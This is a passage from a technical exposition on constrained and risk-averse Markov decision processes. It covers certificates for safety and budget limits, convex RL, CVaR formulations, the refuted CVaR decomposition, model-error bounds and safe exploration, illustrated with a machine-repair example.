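If something must never happen, deleting actions is enough. The procedure deletes every action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. A state with no actions left becomes forbidden too, and the procedure repeats until nothing changes. If the starting state is still allowed, any policy that uses only the remaining actions avoids the forbidden states in every run. The certificate is the list of remaining states and actions, and the checker confirms that each action leads only to states on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model's nonzero probabilities are wrong, but it can fail if the model treats a possible transition as impossible.

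In the occupancy LP, the same requirement is x = 0 for the forbidden states. Discounting does not weaken it in principle, because any chance of a visit makes x positive, but x may be tiny. With γ = 0.9, a visit that is certain to happen at step 150 adds about 10⁻⁸ to x, while solvers commonly tolerate errors of about 10⁻⁶. Deleting the actions avoids this problem.

Budgets are harder. The machine's limit of 0.09 corresponds to an expected discounted total of 0.9 repairs, but a single run of the compliant policy can cost as much as 4.74, if the machine breaks at every opportunity. A worst-case version of the cost bound function proves a limit for every run. It replaces the expected next W with the largest W among the possible next states. With W(working) = 4.75 and W(broken) = 5.275, the checker tests

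- working: 4.75 ≥ 0.9 × 5.275 = 4.7475
- broken: 5.275 ≥ 1 + 0.9 × 4.75 = 5.275.

No run of any policy can therefore cost more than 4.75.

To keep within a tighter budget, the policy must know how much of it is left, so the state has to include that amount. Suppose the machine may have at most n repairs in its lifetime. Each state now includes the machine's condition and the number of repairs left, and the policy can't choose "fast" when none are left. The best policy runs the machine fast until it has used up the repairs. Its normalised reward is 1 for n = 0, 1.29 for n = 1 and 1.46 for n = 2, compared with 1.695 without a limit.

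A policy can meet either kind of limit and still break the other. The best policy under a limit of two repairs has an expected normalised cost of 0.101, which is above the limit of 0.09. The randomised policy meets the 0.09 limit but eventually exceeds any fixed limit on the number of repairs.

Unlike repairs, energy and money don't come in whole units, so the remaining budget has to be rounded. Rounding down is safe because it never overstates what is left. A thousand budget levels multiply the number of states by a thousand, and two such budgets multiply it by a million. Once the state includes the budget, a requirement that 95% of runs stay within it becomes a reachability limit, which caps the probability of reaching an over-budget state at 5%. Limits on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst runs, also need information about past costs.

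Ross and Varadarajan were already studying limits on single runs in the late 1980s. Their work, cited in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024), is about keeping a run's long-run average cost below a threshold with probability 1.

### Convex objectives and limits

Other requirements concern the overall pattern of behaviour. An agent exploring a building should spread its time over the rooms, which one can express as high entropy, −Σ x log x. An agent imitating a demonstrator should have an occupancy measure x close to the demonstrator's x_E, and one can measure the difference by Σ(x − x_E)². Convex reinforcement learning covers such problems. It minimises a convex function f(x), or maximises a concave one, over the occupancy measures that satisfy the flow constraints and possibly further limits g(x) ≤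 0, where g is convex.

Some of these requirements are still linear. "Spend at least 1% of the time in every room" is one linear inequality per room, and maximising the time spent in the least visited room adds one variable to the linear program.

Santos and colleagues give a simple example that isn't linear. A robot enters one of two rooms on its first step and can never leave. Let p be the probability that it goes left, and let γ = 0.9. The robot spends 0.1 of the discounted time at the start, 0.9p in the left room and 0.9(1 − p) in the right room. To favour even coverage, minimise the sum of squares,

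f = 0.01 + 0.81p² + 0.81(1 − p)².

The minimum is 0.415, at p = ½.

No fixed reward makes p = ½ the only best choice. If one room has a higher reward, the best policy always enters that room, and if both have the same reward, every p is equally good. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen because some convex objectives have no deterministic optimal policy, while every reward has one. The machine had a similar problem at its exact multiplier, where all policies tied.

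Their solution is to keep changing the reward. A convex function is the highest of its tangent planes,

f(x) = max over λ of [ λ·x − f*(λ) ],

where λ gives the slope of a plane and f*(λ) its offset. Minimising f then becomes a game. One player chooses λ, which assigns a cost to each state-action pair, and the other chooses a policy that minimises λ·x, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In one version, each round has three steps:

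1. Average the occupancy measures of all policies so far.
2. Set λ to the slope of f at that average.
3. Find the best policy for the cost λ and add it to the collection.

For the robot, the cost of each room is twice the share of time that past policies spent there. Each new policy therefore enters the less used room, and the average approaches p = ½. Standard versions of the game come within about 1/√K of the minimum after K rounds. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) uses the same kind of changing reward to find policies that all perform well but behave differently.

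The guarantee is for the average occupancy measure of the K policies, so the operator still has to decide what to deploy. One option is the single memoryless policy that has this occupancy measure. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) instead draws one of the K policies at random, so the random choice is again made once, at the start. Its method also works when features describe the states, but it can include safety limits only as penalties.

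The problem is no longer convex when the policy is a neural network, because the occupancy measure x depends on the network's weights in a complicated way. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a nonlinear f adds little further difficulty. Common policy-gradient methods already search for a local optimum in small steps, and each step requires only the slope of f at the current x.

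Tangent planes also certify lower bounds on f(x). For any λ, f(x) is at least λ·x − f*(λ), and a function that satisfies suitable Bellman inequalities proves a lower bound on λ·x for every policy. For the robot, let λ be 0.2 at the start and 0.9 in each room. Then λ·x = 0.83 for every policy and f*(λ) = 0.415, so f(x) is at least 0.415 for every policy. Proving that a particular policy meets a convex limit only requires computing its x and evaluating g(x).

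### The finite-trials objection

Suppose the robot must satisfy f ≤ 0.5. The policy with p = ½ meets this limit, since its expected occupancies give f = 0.415. But in every run the robot spends 0.9 of the discounted time in one room and none in the other, which gives f = 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 and breaks the limit.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) raised this as a general objection in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. Convex reinforcement learning evaluates the objective f at the average occupancy, as if the policy had infinitely many runs, while the user sees only a few. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so when f is a cost to be minimized, the theory can make a policy look better than its runs are on average. Their example is a robot that trains in a simulator and then gets a single attempt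 in the real world.

The inequality helps prove that some scores are impossible. No policy has an average occupancy that scores below 0.415, so no policy's runs can average below 0.415 either. But an upper limit on f(x) does not limit the runs' scores.

Mutti and colleagues list linear limits among the problems that the objection doesn't affect. This is correct for expected cost, because the average cost of the runs equals the cost of the average occupancy. But individual runs can still exceed the limit, as the machine shows.

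One reply to the objection is that the gap shrinks as the number of runs grows. Averaging the robot's occupancy over K independent runs before applying f gives an expected score of 0.415 + 0.405/K, which is 0.456 for ten runs and 0.419 for a hundred. This score is the right measure when runs are pooled anyway, for example when many robots collect data for one map.

Another reply is that a single long run may be representative. Santos and colleagues prove that the gap disappears for long-run averages in unichain problems if f is continuous and bounded, because every run of a memoryless policy then settles into the same proportions. The gap can remain if a run may get stuck in one of several parts of the model, as the robot does. In their experiments, adding a little noise, so that every state could lead to every other, removed the gap for long-run averages but not for discounted ones. Discounting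 gives much of the weight to the early steps, which differ from run to run.

If individual runs matter, one can minimise the average of f over runs instead, but the policy then needs memory. Mutti and colleagues describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. A memoryless policy has to choose at random each time it returns to the middle, so if it picks each room with equal probability, it visits the same room twice in half of its runs. Remembering the first room lets the agent explore both in every run. Memory doesn't help the robot that can never leave its room, because every policy scores 0.82.

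Finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard. Santos and colleagues show this with the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a target. The agent includes or skips each number in turn, and f is the squared distance between the sum and the target. If the numbers are 3 and 5 and the target is 4, choosing one of them by a fair coin flip gives an average sum of 4, so the average occupancy scores 0. But the possible sums are 0, 3, 5 and 8, so no single run can score 0.

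The method adds the run's occupancy so far to the state, then uses tree search to choose each action. It had better single-run scores than the policy optimised for average occupancy in eight of nine test settings and tied in the other. On a small imitation task, the mean score fell from 0.02 to 0.002. The search needs a simulator, and the running occupancy has an entry for every state-action pair, which is impractical for large problems. Certifying such a controller would also be difficult, because the proof would have to cover the search algorithm and every possible history.

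## Can limits on rare bad outcomes be written as convex programs?

One way to limit rare bad outcomes is to bound the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a random cost Z, which is the average of Z over the worst β share of cases. With β = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as β shrinks it approaches the largest possible cost. Expected costs fit into the occupancy LP because they are linear in the occupancy measure x. CVaR is not linear in x, and whether a limit on it still gives a convex program depends on which random cost Z represents.

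### A formula with a threshold

The standard formula for CVaR is a minimum over a threshold t,

CVaR_β(Z) = min over t of { t + E[(Z − t)₊] / β },

where (u)₊ is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising t slightly adds to the first term and lowers the second in proportion to the share of cases above t. The two effects balance when exactly a share β of cases lies above t. The expression is then t plus the average excess over t in those cases, which is their average cost.

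The machine policy that chooses fast with probability 50/91 has an occupancy measure that puts weight 0.09 on steps with cost 1 and the rest on steps with cost 0. For the worst 10% of steps, the expression has its minimum, 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, at t = 0 and rises to 0.95 at t = 0.5 and 1 at t = 1. The worst tenth of the steps consists of all the repairs and a few steps with cost 0.

Every threshold t gives a valid upper bound, so t can be part of a certificate, just as any feasible dual point can.

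### Three meanings of risk

Researchers apply CVaR to at least three different things. One is the cost of a single step drawn from the occupancy measure. Another is the discounted total of a whole run, which they call static risk. Nested risk instead applies CVaR anew at every step, to the value of the next state. For the same machine policy and β = 0.1, the results are far apart:

| Meaning | What is random | Worst-10% value |
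|---|---|---|
| Single step | The cost of one step | 0.9 |
| Whole run (static) | The run's discounted total | At most 2.6 |
| Nested | The next state's value, at every step | 4.74 |

The average over the worst tenth of runs can exceed the mean by at most three standard deviations, so the whole-run figure follows from the total's mean of 0.9 and standard deviation of 0.56. For the nested figure, a working machine breaks down at the next step with probability 10/91, which is more than 0.1, so the worst tenth of next states are all breakdowns. The nested figure is therefore the cost of a run in which the machine breaks down at every opportunity.

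### Limits on single steps

An upper limit on the CVaR of a single-step cost depends only on x, but the constraint may not be convex in x. For fixed t the expression is linear in x, and CVaR is the minimum of these linear functions over t, so it is concave in x. An upper limit on a concave function can split the feasible set into separate pieces. CVaR is convex in the random cost, so averaging two costs over the same cases never gives a higher CVaR than the average of their CVaRs. That property doesn't make the constraint convex in x, because choosing a policy changes the probabilities of the cases, not their costs.

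Suppose careful operation needs a supervisor, who costs 0.5 per step, while fast operation costs 0 and a repair still costs 1. The average cost over the worst 30% of steps must be at most 0.51. Always operating carefully gives 0.5 and always operating fast gives 0.508, so both policies comply. Averaging their occupancy measures gives 0.627, which exceeds the limit, because the worst steps now include the repairs of one policy and the supervised steps of the other. A policy complies only if x(fast) is below 0.033 or above 0.846.

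With t fixed, the limit is one more row in the linear program:

t + Σ x(s, a) (c(s, a) − t)₊ / β ≤ d.

The best t is always one of the step costs, so a finite model needs one linear program for each different step cost. Here t = 0 gives the upper piece, t = 0.5 gives the lower piece, and t = 1 gives no piece. A model with 10,000 different step costs would need 10,000 programs.

What a certificate must contain depends on the claim:

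- To prove that one policy complies, a single t is enough, together with a cost bound function for the cost (c − t)₊.
- To prove that every policy complies, a single t is again enough. At t = 0.41 the expression is 0.71 for every policy of the supervised machine, and the policy with x(fast) = 0.7 attains this value. A tight t always exists, because the expression is linear in x and convex in t, which allows the maximum over x and the minimum over t to change places.
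- To prove that no policy complies, the evidence has to cover every t. At t = 0.5, linear programming can prove that no policy meets the row above and earns 1.5. But always fast complies at t = 0 and earns 1.695.

### Training with a moving threshold

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) turns the single-step limit into a training method. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that use the same formula with other functions in place of (u)₊/β. For fixed t, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP with an altered cost, so strong duality holds under the Slater condition. The method therefore uses an outer search over t and an inner search over multipliers and policies.

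Lee and colleagues prove that this arrangement is exact if the best t lies in a range of thresholds that all satisfy the Slater condition. Nobody knows that range in advance, so in practice the method starts from a reasonable guess and searches all thresholds. The result holds approximately for flexible enough neural-network policies.

Keeping t on the outside matters because using a single multiplier for all t can give a loose bound. If the supervised machine's limit is 0.505, the best compliant reward is 1.014, but the smallest upper bound provable with a single multiplier is 1.41. Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality holds without conditions, and this example shows that it fails in the single-multiplier version.

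Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy for the current t and multipliers with any standard method. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm for neural-network policies.
2. Run the policy and record its costs.
3. Raise the multiplier if the policy exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Move t a small step in the direction that improves the objective.

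At the end, the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the run. The search over t is guaranteed to get close to a stationary point, but each round needs a nearly optimal policy, and the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁸ when the measurements are noisy. The stationary point may be only a local optimum. With a limit of 0.51, the supervised machine earns 1.027 at t = 0.5 and 1.695 at t = 0, but no policy meets the limit for most thresholds in between, so a search that starts near 0.5 can stay there.

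Lee and colleagues tested the method on robot-control tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, adding random noise to every action. In the navigation tasks, each step that breaks a rule costs 1. The figures are means over the last ten evaluation episodes:

| Task | Cost, PPO without limits | Cost, new method | Reward, PPO without limits | Reward, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0.0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
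| Circle | 206.74 | 0.0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0.0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

Zero cost in all four tasks is impressive, and Lee and colleagues note that other PPO-based methods for constraints did not reach it in the benchmark's published results. But the Button agent lost 89% of its reward. Ten episodes without a violation are also compatible, at the 95% level, with a violation rate of about 25%.

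These tasks also don't really test CVaR. If a step's cost is either 0 or 1, its CVaR is the expected cost divided by β, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting CVaR is the same as limiting expected cost with a stricter threshold. The velocity tasks are more informative because speed varies continuously. In those tasks, t settled at the speed the agent exceeded in a fraction β of steps, which matches the formula. Training took 5 to 18 million steps and required careful tuning of the step sizes for t and the multiplier.

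### Limits at every risk level at once

A limit at one value of β can split the feasible set, but a suitable limit at every β together is convex. Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, compare the policy with a benchmark distribution Y, which could be the measured step costs of an existing controller. In the version for costs, the policy must satisfy

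Σ x(s, a) (c(s, a) − η)₊ ≤ E[(Y − η)₊] for every level η.

This relation, a form of stochastic dominance, holds exactly when the policy's CVaR is at most the benchmark's at every β. When it holds, anyone whose dislike of cost is an increasing convex function would accept the policy in place of the benchmark. Each inequality is linear in x, and there is no threshold to choose. If Y takes finitely many values, testing η at those values is enough.

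For the supervised machine, let the benchmark cost be 0 in 40% of steps, 0.5 in 50% and 1 in 10%. The inequality at η = 0 limits the mean cost to 0.35, which requires x(fast) to be at least 0.366. The inequality at η = 0.5 requires x(fast) to be at most 0.556. The feasible set is a single interval, and the best reward is 1.456.

In the dual, the multiplier becomes a function v that assigns a penalty to each level of cost. The Bellman inequalities use the reward r − v(c), and the bound on reward gains the term E[v(Y)]. Here v is zero for costs up to 0.5 and then rises at a rate of 82/9, so the penalty is 41/9 for a repair and zero for the supervisor. The earlier values V(working) = 10 and V(broken) = 40/9 still satisfy the inequalities, which proves that no policy meeting the benchmark earns more than 1 + 0.1 × 41/9 ≈ 1.456.

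Haskell and Jain mostly treat long-run averages and prove strong duality under some boundedness assumptions. They describe their discounted version as a limit on the distribution of the discounted total, but it subtracts η at every step before summing, so it limits step costs instead.

### The worst whole runs

Single-step risk is the same for the coin-toss policy and the policy that makes a new random choice at every step, because they have the same occupancy measure x. Both have an expected total cost of 0.9. Under the coin toss, all of the cost falls on 59% of runs, which average 0.9/0.59 = 1.525. Under the other policy every run has some cost, so the worst 59% average less than 1.525. A limit between these two averages would allow the second policy but not the first, so no function of x can express it.

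A single-step certificate still gives a sound bound on whole runs. For any run with total cost C and any t,

(C − t/(1 − γ))₊ ≤ Σ γᵏ (cₖ − t)₊,

where cₖ is the cost at step k. Taking expectations shows that whole-run CVaR is at most single-step CVaR divided by 1 − γ. For the worst 59% this gives 1.525, which the coin toss attains. For the worst 10% it gives 9, which is useless because no run of the machine can cost more than 4.74.

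A tighter bound needs information about the past. For a fixed threshold t on the total, let y be the allowance left, starting at t. After a step with cost c, the allowance becomes (y − c)/γ, where dividing by γ converts it to the next step's scale. A certificate for one policy is then a function W(s, y) that satisfies

W(s, y) ≥ max(0, −y) and W(s, y) ≥ γ E[ W(s′, (y − c)/γ) ].

Applying the second inequality k times and then the first shows that W at the start is at least the expected excess over t after k steps. As k grows, this expected excess approaches that of the whole run, so t + W(s₀, t)/β is an upper bound on CVaR. Without the first inequality, a function that is zero everywhere would pass.

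The allowance is continuous, but a checker can safely round it down to a grid, as with the budgets in the previous section. A grid with 1,000 levels expands a model of 10,000 states to 10 million states, about the size at which Chatterjee and colleagues' tools usually timed out.

Once the state includes past costs, the limit is again linear in the occupancy measure for each fixed threshold. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) rounds the running cost and solves one linear program for each of a range of thresholds. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) uses unknowns for the probability of taking each action in each state at each accumulated cost, and shows that policies need to depend only on the state and that cost. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also tracks the accumulated cost,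 for each fixed value of the risk measure's parameter. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) covers the same approach for the largest single cost in a run and notes that enlarging the state usually takes more computation.

Haskell and Jain later wrote their own occupancy program for the enlarged state. The program is not convex when the threshold is also unknown, so they approximate it by a sequence of linear programs that is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. An impossibility proof again has to cover every threshold, but checking a grid of thresholds is enough, because between two neighbouring grid points the expression can fall below its value at the higher one by at most the spacing. For the machine, whose totals lie between 0 and 4.74, a spacing of 0.01 requires about 475 linear programs and gives an error of at most 0.01.

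Whole-run CVaR also gives some protection against errors in the model. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) relate it to the worst expected cost when an adversary may change the transition probabilities within a budget. If no run is more than ten times as likely in reality as in the model, the true expected cost is at most the modelled CVaR for β = 0.1. A 1% error in every transition probability can compound to that factor of ten after about 231 steps.

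### Risk at every step

Nested risk avoids the larger state. Ruszczynski (2010), in *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes*, derived Bellman equations for it, along with versions of value iteration and policy iteration. A nested certificate for a fixed policy is a function W with one inequality per state,

W(s) ≥ c(s) + γ CVaR_β(W(s′)).

The transition probabilities are now fixed and W is the random cost, so these inequalities are convex in W. They become linear with one threshold per state.

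The trouble is that nested risk is not a sound bound on the average cost of the worst whole runs, even though Chow and colleagues call it very conservative. It is computed from the worst outcomes at every step, as in the machine's 4.74. Suppose a run goes to A or B with equal probability. A costs 4, and B costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The worst half of the runs from B average 2, so nested risk with β = ½ takes the larger of 4 and 2, which is 4. But the worst half of all runs average 4.6, because they include the rare cost of 10.

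*Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) shows that with nested risk, a randomised policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one, even without a limit on cost.

Some other measures of whole-run risk are easier to handle. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* proves that a policy that looks only at the current state can be optimal for undiscounted totals under entropic measures, which are based on the average of an exponential of the cost. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is never smaller than CVaR at the same β when both measure costs, so a proof that EVaR stays within a limit also proves that CVaR does, though the bound may be loose.

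### The decomposition that failed

Whole-run CVaR is hard to optimise partly because it is not consistent over time, as Godbout and Durand note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025). A plan that is best at the start may no longer be best by the same measure halfway through. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a solution in which the state includes a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the accumulated cost, which has no natural upper limit.

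The idea rests on an earlier theorem by Pflug and Pichler. In the example with A and B, 90% of the runs in the worst half come from A and 10% come from B. These are the worst 90% of runs from A, which average 4, and the worst 10% of runs from B, which average 10. Their weighted average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, which is the whole-run CVaR. In general, the theorem gives the CVaR as the highest such average over all permitted ways of dividing the worst runs among the next states. Each next state then has its own risk level, and the calculation can continue from there.

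The theorem holds for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues extended it to finding the best policy by choosing the best action separately for every state and risk level. They published proofs that this gives the optimal policy. They also gave error bounds for a finite grid of risk levels and one calculation that covers every β. Many later papers built on the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

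In 2023 Hau, Delage and colleagues showed that the extension is wrong with a one-step counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. It uses rewards, so the goal is to maximize the average over the worst half of outcomes. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, a safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

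With the safe action, the worst half of cases are those that start in state 1, which average 0. With the risky action, the worst half is made up of all the losses of 50 and some of the payments of 10, and averages −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0.

Now let w be the share of the worst half that the calculation assigns to state 1. For each w, the two actions have the values

- safe: 10 − 10w
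- risky: the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50.

The correct calculation finds each action's lowest value over w and then compares the actions. The lowest value is 0 for the safe action, at w = 1, and −14 for the risky action, at w = 0.4. The decomposition instead chooses the better action at each w and then minimizes over w. It uses the risky action whenever w is above 0.6, so the lowest value is 4, at w = 0.6. No real policy can choose its action based on w, because w is a variable in the calculation that the agent never observes.

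The method replaced a maximum over policies of a minimum over w with a minimum over w of a maximum over policies. The second value can be larger than the first but never smaller. The two were equal for the single-step limit, where the expression was linear in x and convex in t. Here the value is convex in w, but it would also need to behave like a concave function of the policy, and CVaR of a reward is convex in the action probabilities. A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the gap, because the gap exists even in the exact calculation.

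The error can also lead to a bad choice. In another example from Hau and colleagues, the decomposition assigns a value of 100 to its chosen action, whose true CVaR is 0. A third action is worth 50, but the method does not pick it at any risk level. Changing one reward can make the loss arbitrarily large.

The CVaR decomposition still evaluates a fixed policy correctly, and adding the accumulated reward to the state still works. A similar decomposition works for value-at-risk, the threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest. This is because its formula has a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum, and two maxima can always be taken in either order. A published decomposition for EVaR, however, gave wrong values even for a fixed policy.

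### Why the levels conflict

Godbout and Durand traced the failure to the risk levels. They proved that the value from the decomposition is always at least the true CVaR of the reward, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The two values are equal exactly when every history can be assigned a risk level that matches both the truly worst runs and the actions the policy took.

In Hau and colleagues' example with three actions, the computed policy takes action 1 in the first state if the risk level is above 0.5, and action 2 otherwise. The calculation starts at level 0.5 and reaches that state with the level unchanged, so the policy takes action 2. But with action 2, the worst half of the runs are all the runs through that state, so its level should be 1. At level 1 the policy would have taken action 1, and no level is consistent with the action the policy takes at that level.

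A single policy also cannot always be optimal for every risk level. In the same example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the first state at level 0.5, but they then take actions 2, 3 and 1 respectively. One rule cannot prescribe all three actions for the same state and level. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

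### Checking the answer instead of the method

The mistaken claim went uncorrected for eight years. It had published proofs, and people used the method for safety-critical problems. Hau and colleagues thank Yinlam Chow, first author of the 2015 paper, for comments that inspired their work.

A checker for individual answers would have rejected the claimed value of 4 without finding the flaw in the proof. For a reward R and any threshold t, CVaR is at least t − E[(t − R)₊]/β. The safe action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, so for β = ½ this lower bound is 0 for every t from 0 to 10 and negative for all other t. No threshold therefore supports a value of 4.

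The 4 is still a valid upper bound. The decomposition never gives less than the best achievable CVaR, so it proves that no policy's worst half can average more than 4 and that an operator's demand for 5 is impossible to meet. Before deploying the policy, the operator would need separate evidence about it, either from the accumulated reward or from the decomposition with every action fixed in advance.

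## What does a certificate prove when the transition probabilities are estimated?

Suppose the machine's true chance of breaking in fast mode is 0.25 instead of the model's 0.2. The policy that chooses fast with probability 50/91 then has a normalised cost of 0.110, above its limit of 0.09. Under the model its cost is exactly at the limit, so even a small underestimate of the chance of breaking puts the true cost over it. The certificate, W(working) = 0.9 and W(broken) = 1.81, still passes because the checker uses the model's probabilities. With the true probability, the working state would require 0.9 ≥ 0.9225, which is false, and the checker would reject the certificate.

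### How far an error can spread

Let P̂ be the estimated transition probabilities under a fixed policy and P the true ones. The policy's modelled cost satisfies W = c + γP̂W, and its true cost satisfies V = c + γPV. Subtracting gives

V − W = γP(V − W) + γ(P − P̂)W.

Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly and averaging over the starting state gives, on the normalised scale,

true cost − modelled cost = γ Σₛ m(s) Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] W(s′),

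where m(s) is the true share of time in state s. The real machine spends 0.89 of the time working. In that state the model puts 0.0275 too little probability on breaking, and a breakdown raises W by 0.91. The error is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.0275 × 0.91 = 0.020, as it should be.

Now suppose we know only that the model misplaces at most a share e of the probability in each state. The inner sum is then at most e times the spread of W, its largest value minus its smallest, so

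cost error ≤ γ e (max W − min W).

If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, the spread is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the bound becomes γe/(1 − γ). This is the simulation lemma, a standard result. For the machine, the bound that uses W is 0.0225, while the simulation lemma gives 0.247, which is twelve times the actual error. The bound that uses W is tighter because W reflects the fact that a broken machine is back at work one step later, while γ and e do not.

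Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, identify another reason the lemma is loose. The usual proof adds a fresh error of e at every step, even after the total exceeds all the probability there is. They replace the bound with

1 − (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

With γ = 0.999 and e = 0.005, the old bound is 5.0, which is useless because a normalised cost cannot exceed 1. The new bound is 0.83. No bound that uses only γ and e can be tighter, because a two-state example attains this one. In the example's model, the system stays in a zero-cost state forever, but in reality it moves with probability 0.005 per step to a state where it incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how the model is trained. A certificate offers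 another way, because W shows how much each misplaced transition matters. The bound with W also holds when W is only a cost bound function, so an operator can keep an old certificate and add γe(max W − min W) to the cost bound it certified.

### Confidence sets

We rarely know e exactly, but we can bound it from data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency in n independent trials is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. About 740 trials of fast mode give a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence. If a fifth of those trials end in a breakdown, the confidence interval for the breakdown probability runs from 0.15 to 0.25.

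A larger model has many unknown probabilities, and all the intervals must hold at once. With 10,000 probabilities, we can allow each interval a failure probability of 0.05/10,000. Each interval then needs about 2,580 trials for the same margin, only three and a half times as many. The models whose probabilities all lie within their intervals form a confidence set.

The operator still has to decide which model in the set to plan for. The table shows the highest probability of choosing fast that meets the 0.09 limit under each assumption, and the resulting policy's actual cost.

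| Assumed chance of breaking | Probability of choosing fast | Cost if the truth is 0.20 | Cost if the truth is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (optimistic) | 0.733 | 0.117 | 0.142 |
| 0.20 (the estimate) | 0.549 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 0.25 (pessimistic) | 0.440 | 0.073 | 0.090 |

Optimistic planning helps a learner because it leads the learner to try fast mode more often, and those trials shrink the interval. If fast mode is worse than hoped, the learner will find out from the data. Pessimistic planning protects the limit but gathers less data about fast mode, the action whose effects are uncertain.

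Optimistic planning is still a linear program. Its unknowns are x(s, a, s′), the share of time spent in s, taking a and then moving to s′. Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, give the conditions under which such an x is valid for episodes of fixed length, and show how to read both a policy and a model from it. The probability of moving to s′ is x(s, a, s′) divided by the sum of x(s, a, ·). An interval on that ratio becomes linear once we multiply through:

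0.15 x(fast) ≤ x(fast, broken) ≤ 0.25 x(fast).

The solver then picks the policy and the most favorable model together, so this program cannot express the pessimistic requirement that the limit hold for every model in the set.

### How much data does learning take?

Many results assume a simulator that the learner can query from any state and action. In the worst case, the learner needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best reward while exceeding the limits by at most ε. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) reduces this to about 1/ε for a given problem. Its method first identifies which entries of x are positive at an optimal corner of the occupancy LP and which limits are tight. It then only has to solve linear equations as new samples arrive, adjusting the right-hand sides to the remaining budget.

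However, the new bound depends on Δ, the gap between the best corner and the others, and on the size of the problem. Without cost limits, it grows as |S|⁴, while the worst-case bound grows as |S|. For a thousand states and γ = 0.9, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below roughly 10⁻¹⁰ Δ, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the bound alone does not give an operator enough reason to switch.

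### Limits that hold during learning

The guarantee above is about the final policy, and most of the learning methods described earlier allow some violation along the way.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require the expected cost to stay within the limit in every episode. A learner that knows nothing cannot promise this for its first episode, so it must start with a known safe policy and an upper bound b on that policy's cost, with b strictly below the limit d. Suppose the learner wants to explore with a policy whose cost could be as high as w, where w is above d. It runs the safe policy with probability

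(w − d)/(w − b)

and the exploratory one otherwise, so the average cost is at most d. On the machine, "always careful" costs 0 and "always fast" costs at most 0.184 if the breakage probability is at most 0.25. The learner can therefore explore with "always fast" in 49% of runs.

The constraints that the October 2026 paper calls hard are limits on expected cost, averaged over the learner's own coin toss. The learner tosses the coin once and follows the chosen policy for the whole episode. In an episode where the learner explores, the expected cost can be 0.184, twice the limit.

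A safe policy with little slack makes learning slow, since the learner can then rarely explore. Let ζ₀ be the slack of the known policy and ζ the largest slack any policy has. Zuo and Stradi's method spends its first phase looking for a policy with more slack. In each round it

1. solves an optimistic linear program for the policy with the most slack,
2. computes a pessimistic lower bound on that policy's slack,
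3. stops if the lower bound is at least half the optimistic estimate, and otherwise explores with the policy, mixed with the safe one as above.

The resulting policy has slack of at least ζ/2 and becomes the new safe policy. The table gives the regret bounds for a million episodes with ζ₀ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, ignoring constants, logarithms and problem size.

| Analysis | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
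| Earlier bound for the basic mixing method | √K/ζ₀² | 10,000,000 |
| New bound for the same method | √K/ζ₀ | 100,000 |
| Search for a better safe policy first | √K/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ) | 11,000 |

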